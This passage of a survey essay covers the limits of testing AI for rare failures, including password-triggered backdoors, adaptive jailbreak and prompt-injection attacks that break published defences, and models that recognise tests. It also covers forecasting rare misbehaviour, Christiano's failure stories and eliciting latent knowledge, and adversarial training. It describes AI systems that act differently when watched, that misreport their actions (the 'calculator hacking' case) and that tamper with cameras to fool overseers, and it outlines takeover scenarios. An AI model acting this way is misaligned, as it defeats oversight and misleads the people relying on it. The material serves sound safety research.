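A program judged the answers, and at this scale even rare mistakes matter. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge made fewer mistakes than that, at most about two false alarms per 100,000 answers, though it may have done worse on other models. Requests that never produced a harmful answer could still each have a failure rate of up to three in 10,000, by the same 3/n rule.

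### Failures that wait for a trigger

The bound is correct but almost useless for a model that fails only when its input contains a secret password. A password of 20 random lower-case letters has about 2 × 10²⁸ possible values, and a developer who tried a billion every second would need some 630 billion years to try them all. The model would pass every feasible test, and its failure rate in ordinary use would be negligible, but any person or system that could supply the password could make it fail.

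The early reply to Christiano pointed out that outside attackers cannot guess the password either. Finding no failures under attack is therefore no more reassuring in this case than finding none in ordinary use.

Besides a password, the trigger could be any sign that a test is over, such as news of an event that happened after the developer ran the tests. A tester can invent a news story or type in a false date, but some signs are hard to fake. If the trigger is the factors of a large number that nobody has yet factored, a tester can't find them with any realistic amount of computing, though doing so may become easy later.

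*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who controls a model's training can plant flaws that no tester can detect. The proof concerns deliberate sabotage and does not show that ordinary training produces such flaws. But it means that no amount of testing can replace an assumption about where the model came from and how its failures are likely to be distributed across its inputs.

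### Defences that failed once attackers studied them

A fixed test set uses the same prompts against every defence, but an attacker can study a particular defence before choosing an input. Researchers have repeatedly found that defences do well on fixed tests and badly against people who have studied the defence.

The research on language models concerns two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model do something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material the model reads, to make it act against the user's wishes. Prompt injection is closer to what Christiano wanted to rule out, although a model that falls for it may only be mistaken about whose instructions to follow.

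In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 published defences against adversarial inputs. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks that the team adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two defences against prompt injection had stopped all but about 1% of the attacks in a fixed benchmark, yet adaptive attacks got past both more than 95% of the time. The team also ran an online contest with over 500 participants, who found successful attacks in every scenario, although the fixed attacks had succeeded in none.

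Defences for image classifiers have a longer record of failure. Nasr and colleagues cite papers from 2017, 2018 and 2020 that broke defences published at leading conferences. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher on the team, told alignment researchers in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that ten years and more than nine thousand papers had brought very limited progress. The best accuracy under attack on a standard set of small images had climbed steadily until 2020, then levelled off over the next four years. Carlini also demonstrated an attack on a defence published that year at a top security conference. Changing one character in the inventors' test code cut the defence's accuracy from 92% to 5%.

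More recent models resist attacks better, but not completely. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers three Anthropic models and 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed attacks nearly always failed. Counting only the prompts that each model answered, adaptive attacks succeeded 10.1% of the time against Opus 4.8, 9.7% against Fable 5 and 12.1% against its successor, Fable 5.1. A simpler attack, a single attempt at persuasion, succeeded 0.7% of the time against Fable 5 but 9.5% against Fable 5.1, so a newer version isn't necessarily harder to break. These rates are far below 90%, but the attackers and targets differ too much from those of Nasr and colleagues for the gap to measure progress. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (November 2026) still described defences that looked strong on fixed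 benchmarks but failed against adaptive attackers.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computation that would take. Someone who defines security by the computation needed to find a bad input could object that this leaves out the most important number. Nasr and colleagues answer that if a cluster of ordinary processors can break a defence within a day, it is not hard to break in the sense cryptographers rely on. The objection is stronger for attackers with few resources, whom even a breakable defence may deter.

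An attack that fails is harder to interpret than one that succeeds. Carlini said it takes two days to find out whether a defence for image classifiers works, because the same automatic procedure that trains a classifier can also search for inputs that fool it. Nobody knows how to run that search reliably on language models, so if one survives an attack, it may be secure, or the attackers may have lacked skill. KataGo's rule against premature passing looked like a complete defence for 1,000 games, until a different attacker beat it.

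Outside checks would help, but they may be scarce. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external attack on its central claim. Only one person coded the papers, and with so small a sample, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%.

### Models that recognise tests

Nearly all these tests assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in real use, which may be false for a model that can distinguish the two.

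Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read records of its own work and classify each as a test or real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from each traditional test suite as tests, but only 5.38% of the real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". In tests designed to reveal misaligned behaviour, statements that it was being tested appeared in the model's written reasoning in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

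A model might misbehave only in conversations it takes to be real, and recognise 98.9% of tests. Out of a million tests, only 11,000 would then show how it behaves when it thinks a conversation is real. If it passed all of them, the upper bound on its failure rate in such conversations would be 3/11,000. At a billion uses a day, that bound would allow roughly 260,000 failures a day instead of 3,000.

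This is a worst case because the copies of GPT-5.2 were answering a direct question about a finished record. A model that could recognise a test if asked may never consider the question while it works, or it may notice and behave no differently. Its written reasoning gives some indication of which is happening, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

Models can also mistake a real environment for a test. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude models that broke into real outside systems during tests had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

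One remedy is to build tests from real use. Williams and colleagues took conversations users had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 recognised or reasoned about tests in these simulations at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations.

### What tests can establish

Tests provide the strongest evidence when they refute a claim. A single bad input disproves the claim that a system has none, however many tests the system passed before. Tests showed that superhuman Go programs can be easy to beat and that most of the 12 defences did not work. Arguments about security often rest on unchecked assumptions, and an experiment can show that one of them is false.

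Carlini gave a further reason to test with adversaries, even when the concern is accidents rather than attacks. If someone trying to cause a failure cannot, it is unlikely to happen by chance. This holds only if the adversary is capable and has access to whatever might trigger the failure, so it does not cover the secret password. Within those limits, failed attacks support a claim about the worst case much better than the same number of random tests.

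Tests also provide numbers that people need to make their arguments. Someone who argues that a grader is accurate enough for an AI to search through ten million plans has to know the grader's error rate. Gao and colleagues also used experiments to find the constants in their laws, which describe how far developers can optimise against a reward model before quality falls. Researchers disagree about whether such findings will generalise well to more capable models.

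### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Developers can sometimes extrapolate from a small test to failures that it did not contain. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of them at Anthropic, based a method on the fact that a query can have a measurable chance of producing a bad answer even if it has not produced one yet. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability. The method has four steps:

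1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in a small evaluation set.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the fraction of queries scoring higher.
4. Extend the line to the fraction 1/n, and read off the score to expect from the riskiest of n queries.

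The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For a wide class of distributions, the far end of the tail approaches this shape whatever the rest of the distribution looks like, so −log p for the riskiest query shrinks as a power of the number of queries. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. This tenfold increase in queries halves the exponent. The forecast halves it again with each further tenfold increase, giving 10⁻² for 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ for 100,000. A failure that was very unlikely to appear in the evaluation would be likely to appear in use.

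Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote up to 100,000 queries about each, so the researchers could check forecasts from a small subset against the rest. When they used 900 queries to forecast how risky the worst of 90,000 would be, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

Over all settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

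The researchers also forecast the chance that at least one query produces a bad answer. This chance can be high even if each query is unlikely to produce one. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 20,000 chance of producing a bad answer, at least one almost certainly will. When the researchers forecast this chance from 1,000 evaluation queries, they were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

Most of these experiments saved computing time by tracking the probability of one harmful sentence, although a model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time. Another experiment used multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, and varied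 the instructions that set the model's role. The forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned choice was off by 0.05 on average.

The largest simulated deployments in the study had at most a thousand times as many queries as the evaluation, because anything larger would have been too expensive to check. Jones and colleagues expected the method to extend to billions of queries. They did not study changes in the kind of query, and their simulated attackers did not learn from the model's replies. The method also assumes that the ten riskiest queries in the evaluation belong to the same smooth tail as the riskiest query in use. A model with a secret password breaks that assumption, because one can't learn how it responds to the password from queries that don't contain it.

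*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes forecasting from estimating the probability of one specified rare event. A forecast shows when failures are likely to appear as use grows, while a direct estimate gives the probability of that event more precisely.

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to make such estimates with fewer samples. They altered the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gave harmful answers more often, sampled answers from that version, and corrected for the change. If the original model gives an answer x with probability P(x) and the unsafe version gives it with probability Q(x), each harmful answer in the sample counts as P(x)/Q(x) of a failure. An answer that the unsafe version gives a thousand times as often as the original therefore counts as a thousandth of a failure. The average over all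 samples equals the original model's failure rate in expectation, if the unsafe version can produce every harmful answer that the original can.

In one study, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Plain testing needed 10 to 20 times as many samples. In the same study, innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to another.

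That method requires access to the model's internals, but in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) needed only to send prompts and read replies. They looked for prompts that produced somewhat severe behaviour, searched among similar prompts for worse behaviour, and repeated the process. The probability of the worst behaviour is the product of the probabilities at each stage. If one prompt in ten passes at each of four stages, that probability is one in 10,000, though no stage involves an event rarer than one in ten.

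Eshra and colleagues produced estimates with as few as 200 evaluations, on models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But they studied excessively long and repetitive answers, not attempts to harm anyone. The prompts came from an artificial distribution, and the estimates changed substantially when they used a different one. They therefore present their figures as a common standard for comparing models, not as forecasts of failures in real use.

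Williams and colleagues use simulations to forecast how often a model will misbehave in real use. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results. Across this release and two earlier ones, the simulations predicted the direction of change correctly 84% of the time when a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same, because many rates barely changed.

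Its worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real software environments. Without those differences, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

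Even with better software, a simulation would probably miss rare catastrophes. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest including more of the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correcting for the imbalance, much as Angell and colleagues did with answers. That can work only if past conversations contain something that triggers the failure, and a model with new abilities may fail in ways that no past conversation would trigger. Other researchers are trying to estimate the rates of rare failures from a model's weights instead of from samples of its behaviour.

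## Looking for failures on paper

Developers cannot test an alignment method on AI that does not exist yet, so they have to reason about how the method might fail. Christiano described a procedure for doing this in *My research methodology* (2021). He wanted to rule out what he called egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it.

As in his 2017 essay, Christiano wanted a method that would work whatever neural networks turn out to learn. He judged a method by whether anyone could tell a plausible failure story about it, meaning a consistent account of how it could produce an egregiously misaligned AI.

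### The procedure

Christiano alternates between proposing methods and trying to defeat them:

1. Propose an alignment method that avoids every failure found so far.
2. Tell a plausible story in which the method produces an egregiously misaligned AI, or an AI too weak or expensive to compete with ones built without it.
3. Add detail until the story contradicts itself or known facts, or until it is convincing.
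4. If the story collapses, look for another. If it holds up, repair the method or replace it.
5. If no repair works, look for an explicit assumption about the world that would exclude the remaining stories.
6. If that fails too, generalise the stories into a reason why no method can work.

When nobody can think of a story in which the method fails, the researcher specifies the method more precisely, which usually makes it easier to attack. If nobody can find a failure even when the method is fully specified, it is ready to build and test.

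Adding an assumption weakens the method's guarantee, but other people can see the assumption and dispute it. Christiano's example is the strategy-stealing assumption, which is roughly that people with aligned AI can copy any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence. Finding a general reason why no method works would also be useful, because it would show which facts about the world an alignment method has to rely on.

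One story about how a method could fail is enough to reject it, however unlikely the story is, because the method has to work in the worst case. This rule also saves time, since it is often easier to think of one such story than to work out how the method usually behaves.

### Three methods and three stories

Christiano's first case is an AI that learns from human feedback. One model learns to predict what the AI's cameras will show if the AI takes a given series of actions. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the AI searches for the plan with the highest predicted rating.

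In the failure story, the predictive model is more accurate than the raters' own understanding of the world. Some plans gain influence in ways that the model can predict but people cannot see, and the AI could use that influence to take over the cameras and show false footage. The search selects a plan that does this because false footage can look better than any future the AI could actually bring about.

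Christiano tested the story by adding detail. For instance, the AI might be designing a computing cluster. It changes some configuration files, which opens a security hole that nobody understands, and sends a harmless-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. The attacker then corrupts the benchmarks that people use to judge the cluster. Christiano thought something like this was likely to happen eventually, though far from certain. He rejected the method because he could find no contradiction in the story.

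The obvious fix is to give the raters AI assistants that point out consequences the raters would have missed. In one version, called iterated amplification, the assistants keep splitting a hard question into easier ones until people can check them.

The second story is about information that these assistants cannot reach. Training searches through a huge number of possible models of the physical world and keeps one that predicts video well. That model also predicts events off camera, such as what code a computer is running, and these predictions are valuable and hard to replace. But the search took far more computation than the AI can do once it is deployed, and produced too many intermediate results for the AI to memorise. The assistants therefore cannot repeat the search in pieces that people could check.

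People then have two bad options. If they refuse to use the model, competitors who use it will overtake them. If they use it, the AI may choose a plan in which computers out of view hack the cameras, and the assistants can't warn anyone.

A method called imitative generalization tries to avoid this by searching only among models that people can understand with help from their assistants. It looks for a model z that people find plausible and that also lets them predict the data. One simple way to score a candidate is

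log P(z) + log P(data | z),

where the first term measures how plausible people find z before seeing the data, and the second measures how well they can predict the data if they believe z.

For the third story, Christiano imagined that the best model describes the world atom by atom. It predicts the video by reading the recorded bits from the simulated atoms of the computer that stores them. Adding a fact h about which groups of atoms are people or cameras leaves the second term unchanged, because the predictions were already as good as they could be. It changes the first term by log P(h | z), which is never above zero. The search therefore does not favor including h, and people end up with a model that predicts every pixel but that they cannot use to tell whether someone has hacked the camera.

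This story is impossible as told, because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. Christiano repaired it by having the model represent parts of the world at a rougher, higher level, while still using concepts that are lower-level than human ones or alien to people. The difficulty remained, and Christiano concluded that this version could probably happen.

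One reader asked why people would not notice that they could learn nothing from the model about what they care about, and have the AI find another. That would prevent the disaster, but the method would then have to find a model that people can understand and that predicts equally well. If it cannot, it fails on competitiveness instead.

### What counts as plausible

Christiano treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it is not. A story can be very strange, as long as it does not contradict itself or anything known about the world.

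Many of the stories involve models far simpler than any real neural network, such as one that only derives conclusions from a list of axioms. Christiano allows them because a powerful model will probably do something like logical deduction, among many other things, and because he had seen no alignment method that works only on complicated models. A more complex model is more likely to have *some* part with a convenient property, such as a neuron that is easy to interpret, but less likely to have that property in *every* part. He therefore doubted that a method that fails on simple models would work on complicated ones.

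The imagined model has to be capable. Nobody needs to align a system that cannot use language or roughly understand what people want, so a failure story does not count if it depends on the model being weak.

This reasoning may lead researchers to reject methods that would work well in practice. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano's research organisation, acknowledges that the approach may completely miss methods that exploit structure found in realistic models.

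### Eliciting latent knowledge

In all three stories, the AI has information about the world that the cameras do not show and people cannot get. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) made this a problem in its own right in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They present their work as a game in which a builder proposes training methods and a breaker looks for counterexamples.

Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. As in the human-feedback case, it chooses its actions by searching for those whose predicted camera footage people would rate highest. Some of these actions are too complicated for people to follow, and might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the AI's predictive model, or predictor, must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation. The task is to train a second component, the reporter, to read the predictor's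 internal state and truthfully answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

The builder first proposes training the reporter on cases so simple that people are sure of the answer, hoping it will stay truthful in harder cases.

To attack this, the breaker supposes that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables with arrows showing which depend on which, and it allows the probabilities of unknown variables to be worked out from known ones. Two very different reporters could then come out of training:

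- The *direct translator* finds the predictor's variables that describe where the diamond is, and converts them into human terms.
- The *human simulator* looks only at the actions and the footage, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator agree whenever people can tell what happened, which covers all the training data. They disagree when tampering would fool a person, and then only the direct translator is right. If the people labelling the data make any mistakes, training will favour the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes. This doesn't prove that training would produce the human simulator, but the breaker wins the round because nothing rules it out.

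The builder could next try to penalise complexity. The direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary, while the human simulator needs an entire model of human reasoning. Training would then minimise

(errors on the training questions) + λ · (complexity of the reporter),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Since neither reporter makes errors on these questions, the simpler one wins. But the human simulator's complexity depends only on how people reason, so it stays at some fixed value S. The direct translator's complexity may grow with the size of the predictor, as more layers come between the predictor's variables and human concepts. If it grows past S, the penalty favours the human simulator.

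Christiano and colleagues played many such rounds, including these:

| Builder's proposal | Breaker's counterexample |
|---|---|
| Let the person operating the vault try to fool observers, then label the data | A reporter that simulates a more thorough observer also gets these cases right, but misses tricks that no human understands |
| Use AI assistants to extend human understanding first | Training may find knowledge that the assistants could reach only at much greater cost |
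| Have people adopt whichever Bayes net predicts best | The best net may have no variable for "diamond" |
| Penalise reporters that work with many different predictors, as a human simulator would | A human simulator can check for one particular predictor and answer nonsensically with any other |

None of the proposals worked in the worst case, though some made the breaker's task harder. Christiano gave a 50% chance that the problem has a worst-case solution and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

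### The prize contest

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to play the builder. According to its *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a proposal could earn between $5,000 and $50,000 if it handled every counterexample described so far, even if it didn't solve the whole problem and the breaker could defeat it with a new counterexample.

The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and gave 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. It then published counterexamples to the main families of proposals, which covered about 90% of the entries.

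One family of proposals, submitted by several entrants, relied on continuity by penalising reporters whose answers change sharply when the predictor's internal state changes only a little. Suppose a thief blocks the camera with a screen that shows a film of the untouched room, then steals the diamond. If the screen goes up slowly, the camera catches it, but a slightly faster screen could go up between two frames. This tiny change would switch the human simulator's answer from "stolen" to "safe", while the direct translator would say "stolen" both times.

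The counterexample is a predictor that stores its picture of the world as sentences. Adding the word "not" hardly changes the predictor's state but can reverse what it represents, so truthful answers would also change sharply.

ARC had already considered most of the approaches entrants proposed, and it had not expected their ideas to converge so much. This might mean the best ideas are easy to find, or that reading the same report led entrants in the same directions.

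### Is "plausible" too vague?

Rohin Shah, the alignment researcher who questioned Turner's proposal, liked the procedure but could not see how to tell a valid story from an invalid one. He offered a story that seems to defeat every method. In it, the designers fail to consider some circumstance C, the model learns a rule that works everywhere except in C, and then C occurs. This is always possible, so it seems to meet Christiano's standard.

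Christiano replied that he starts there, but the story still has to explain what the rule is and why following it in C would lead the model to kill people. He usually begins by describing a model that behaves well in training and kills people later. Then he tries to refute the story by finding another model that does better in training or is easier to learn, since training would probably produce that one instead. He admitted that this takes judgement, because nobody can specify every detail, and at some point he has to accept that a story is plausible enough. Shah did not dispute this, but still doubted being able to apply the method without Christiano's intuitions.

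Researchers must also judge which assumptions they may add. One reader wanted to assume that a model is very unlikely to make one particular disastrous misprediction. The procedure has no rule for deciding whether this assumption is reasonable or just ignores the problem.

Christiano and colleagues reduced the vagueness by restricting what counts as a counterexample. The breaker has to show that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it has the information to detect the error. Even so, the contest's judges said they made many fuzzy judgement calls and applied slightly different standards in the first and second halves.

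The vagueness does little harm when a detailed story shows how a particular method fails. Anyone can check that the human simulator and the direct translator give the same answers on the training data, whatever they think "plausible" means. The vagueness matters much more when a researcher concludes that no plausible story remains, because the researcher may not have thought of one. Failed attacks on language models are hard to interpret for the same reason.

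### The comparison with early cryptography

Christiano pointed out that other fields have begun this way. Early in modern cryptography, researchers looked for stories about how someone might learn something about a secret. They only gradually arrived at formal definitions such as semantic security, which requires that an encrypted message give an attacker with limited computing power essentially no useful information about its contents. Researchers studying interactive proofs, in which one party convinces another by answering its questions, also worked with intuitive ideas of "cheating" and "learning" before they could define them.

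Most computer scientists leave this informal stage quickly. They have an advantage over alignment researchers, because a theorist can fully specify a network of points and lines on which an algorithm fails, while nobody can fully specify a story about the world. Christiano considered this a real difference but usually one of degree, since theorists rarely need to write out the whole network. He also noted that few people had worked on alignment this way, so it was unclear whether the informal stage had lasted unusually long.

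Wei Dai, who had earlier debated Christiano about adversaries, asked why the comparison did not make Christiano more pessimistic, as it had Dai. Formal definitions and proofs can be wrong, and Dai wondered what Christiano would do if nobody could be confident in them. In Christiano's experience, theorists can easily describe attacks that a system's security proof does not cover, and such gaps remain mostly because people don't care enough to close them. He guessed that this was true of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers securely. If he is right, a determined search for failure stories should find most gaps before anyone relies on a method. But this was his impression, and he did not work through any cases.

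### The odds, and what experiments would add

In 2021, Christiano estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a method that seems to work, meaning that nobody can tell a plausible failure story about it. He attributed it to "a soup of optimistic intuitions". One was that theoretical problems surprisingly often end in either a solution or a clear understanding of why there isn't one. Another was that egregious misalignment feels avoidable.

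Yudkowsky objected to Christiano's description of such misalignment as an extreme and somewhat strange failure, arguing that it is the default result of optimising for almost anything and that nobody can yet write down a concrete design that avoids it. Christiano changed the wording but kept the intuition. He compared the problem to a malicious compressed file that makes a computer record its owner's keystrokes and send them to a stranger. Badly written software may allow this by default, but programmers can prevent it by writing the code correctly, regardless of how the compression works. The comparison explains why a solution might exist, but it is little evidence that anyone will find one.

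Even for a method that survived the procedure, Christiano expected to have at best convincing arguments and several years of failed attempts to find a failure story, not a proof of safety. Experiments could still reveal failures that nobody had imagined, or differences between real training and the version on paper. They would also be needed to settle questions that theory leaves open, such as whether an aligned system costs 1.01 or 101 times as much as an unaligned one. He expected this practical work to need far more investment than the theory, perhaps orders of magnitude more. He also thought there was a roughly even chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and only empirical work would matter, so he wanted both kinds of research to proceed at once.

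### Where the problem stands in 2026

Eliciting latent knowledge remains an open problem. A 2026 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog lists it among alignment tasks that are hard to supervise, unlike failures such as jailbreaks, which have public benchmarks.

In October 2024, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described most of the approaches in its 2021 report as "alternatives that we are no longer pursuing" (*A bird's eye view of ARC's research*). Its next approach, introduced in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), is to examine why a model makes a prediction. If the model usually predicts an image of the diamond because the diamond is there, a detector could flag any case where it predicts the same image for a different reason.

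That approach is now mostly on hold. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. ARC now focuses on explaining networks well enough to estimate their behaviour from their weights.

Christiano returned to lead ARC in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he gave it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. This does not revise his 2021 odds, which were for different goals and had no deadline. He now thinks the large majority of alignment work should go into scientific understanding, which he believes he underrated in 2016, and a smaller effort into fundamentally new methods.

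The problem with the cameras remains. Christiano hopes that ARC's tools could estimate the chance that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident, and that this estimate would rise sharply when a model tried to take over. But it would not rise for a takeover that no investigation could uncover. He wrote that to deal with this, researchers will need a way to refer to the causes of what people observe, as well as to the observations themselves. ARC has not spent much time on this recently, because Christiano expects finding explanations at all to be the main obstacle.

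## Training and amplification that make bad inputs harder to find

In adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs on which a model fails, and the developer trains the model on the inputs found. Amplification techniques combine many runs of a model into a system that fails less often or is harder to attack. Neither approach is guaranteed to remove every bad input, but developers hope to make the remaining ones so hard to find that nobody encounters them in practice.

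### Adversarial training

Let θ stand for the model's weights and L(θ, x) for its loss on an input x. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss low. Adversarial training looks for weights that solve

min over θ of [ max over x in X of L(θ, x) ],

where X is the set of inputs the adversary may choose. The inner part picks the input that the model handles worst, and the outer part adjusts the weights so that the model does as well as possible even there.

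Nobody can compute the inner maximum for a large model, so developers approximate it with a loop:

1. Train the model on ordinary data.
2. Have an adversary, which may be a person, a program or both, search for inputs on which the model fails.
3. Have an overseer confirm that these are real failures.
4. Add them to the training data with the correct answers, and retrain.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the adversary finds nothing more.

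The loss on any input the search finds is at most the true maximum, so the loop reduces only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. As with failed attacks on language models, finding nothing may only mean that the search was too weak.

Christiano illustrated the difficulty by supposing that the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. A day of searching would find 16 failures. Searching a thousand times as long, for almost three years, would find only ten more, because 2¹⁰ is about a thousand. If a million copies of the model ran for a year, and each second of use counted as a second of search, they would run into 44 failures, including 18 that the three-year search had missed.

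Real failures may not be spaced like this, and training on one failure may also fix similar ones. But the illustration shows why more computing power alone may not be enough. One critic of Christiano's proposal thought that an adversary with enough extra information might find every important failure, but saw no way for the developers to know that it had.

### Helping the adversary

Developers can help an adversary find bad inputs by letting it look inside the model, because it learns little from only trying inputs and watching the outputs. Christiano imagined aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. After generations of selection, the humans solve every problem they get, and tests of their behaviour suggest that they always will. If the aliens could read the humans' thoughts, they might discover that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise. The aliens would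 then know to test what the humans do when they see a chance to escape.

Many rounds of training on failures found this way may leave only those that the developers' tools cannot reveal, because each round removes the ones they detect. Christiano advised developers who are at all unsure of their methods to treat a potentially catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project, instead of training the failure away and carrying on.

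An adversary cannot write down some bad inputs in advance, however much it knows about the model. In relaxed adversarial training, which Christiano also proposed, the adversary only has to describe such an input. The essay *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* develops the proposal and calls the description a pseudo-input. As a hard case, it considers a model triggered by the factors of RSA-2048, a large number that nobody had factored when the essay appeared. The adversary can still propose "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048".

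The essay treats each description as a condition α that an input may or may not meet. It approximates the chance of unacceptable behaviour in use as

max over α of [ P(α) · P(unacceptable behaviour | α) ].

Training penalises the model in proportion to the overseer's estimate of the product of two probabilities, the chance that an input meeting the description turns up and the chance that the model then behaves unacceptably. Honest mistakes count as acceptable, so the penalised behaviour is close to what Christiano calls malign failures.

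Christiano set two conditions for a useful set of descriptions. A good model must still be able to behave acceptably under all of them without too much difficulty, and the adversary must be able to easily find one that exposes a bad model. These conditions conflict. If the adversary could propose "an input that would make this model want to kill everyone", its task would be trivial, but no model could pass, because the description assumes the failure. If the adversary can use only narrow descriptions, they might all miss the inputs that actually make the model fail. Weighting the penalty by P(α) reduces the conflict, because a description that almost no real input fits adds very little to it.

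The second factor is the hardest to estimate. Nobody can run the model on the factors of RSA-2048, so the overseer would have to infer from the model's internals how it would respond to them, perhaps by finding a component that multiplies numbers in the input and compares the result with RSA-2048. Relaxed adversarial training therefore depends on tools for understanding neural networks that work even on a model trying to deceive the overseer.

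The proposal also builds the overseer from copies of the model it oversees. If the model has already become deceptive, its overseer may be too. The essay suggests using an older, trusted version of the model for oversight, locating the point in training where the bad behaviour began, and retraining from just before it.

A simpler relaxation lets the adversary change the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. If h(x) stands for the activations that an input x produces, training solves

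min over θ of the average over x of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, h(x) + δ) ],

where δ is the adversary's change and ε limits its size. Suppose a secret password would put the model into a state in which it misbehaves. The adversary might reach that state by changing the activations directly, without ever finding the password. But the state may be further away than ε allows. The adversary can also reach many states that no input could produce, so some of the training goes into situations that cannot arise.

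*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites latent adversarial training, a 2024 version of this method, among several methods that use a model's internals to train it. The paper's own defence reads the protected model's activations but does not train that model to resist changes to them.

### Redwood's attempt to prevent injuries

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research tried adversarial training on a deliberately simple task in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). The researchers wanted a system that could continue a story without ever injuring a character. They chose injuries as an arbitrary stand-in for catastrophes, one that non-experts could recognise.

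A language model took three sentences of fan fiction and generated a fourth. A smaller model, the classifier, then estimated the chance that the new sentence introduced an injury or made one worse. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system generated another sentence and repeated the check until one passed.

The researchers first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled examples. They then collected sentences designed to fool it:

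- 1,492 examples that contractors wrote by hand
- 12,514 paraphrases of such examples, written by GPT-3
- 4,904 examples that contractors wrote with the help of special tools

A contractor using the tools started with a passage that described an injury and edited it, keeping the injury, until the classifier's estimate fell below 5%. The interface highlighted the words that most influenced the estimate. Clicking on a word brought up replacements, ranked by how much each would lower the estimate. In an informal trial, one contractor found a successful example every 20 minutes with the replacement tool, but only one in three and a half hours without it. A later comparison found that the tools about doubled contractors' speed on the weak examples they usually produced.

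Even before adversarial training, filtering with the classifier cut the rate of injuries in ordinary stories from 2.4% to about 0.003%. The estimate for the final classifier was 0.002%, but this does not show an improvement, because each classifier missed two of the 2,447 injuries in the test set. Ziegler and colleagues set the threshold at about 0.2%, so the system rejected more than half of the proposed sentences, but people who compared the filtered and unfiltered sentences still rated them almost equally good.

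Redwood estimated that finding one of the original classifier's failures through random sampling would require labelling about 30,000 examples, at a cost of around $10,000. A contractor with the tools found one in 13 minutes, for about $8. Finding a failure in the final classifier with the tools took 26 minutes.

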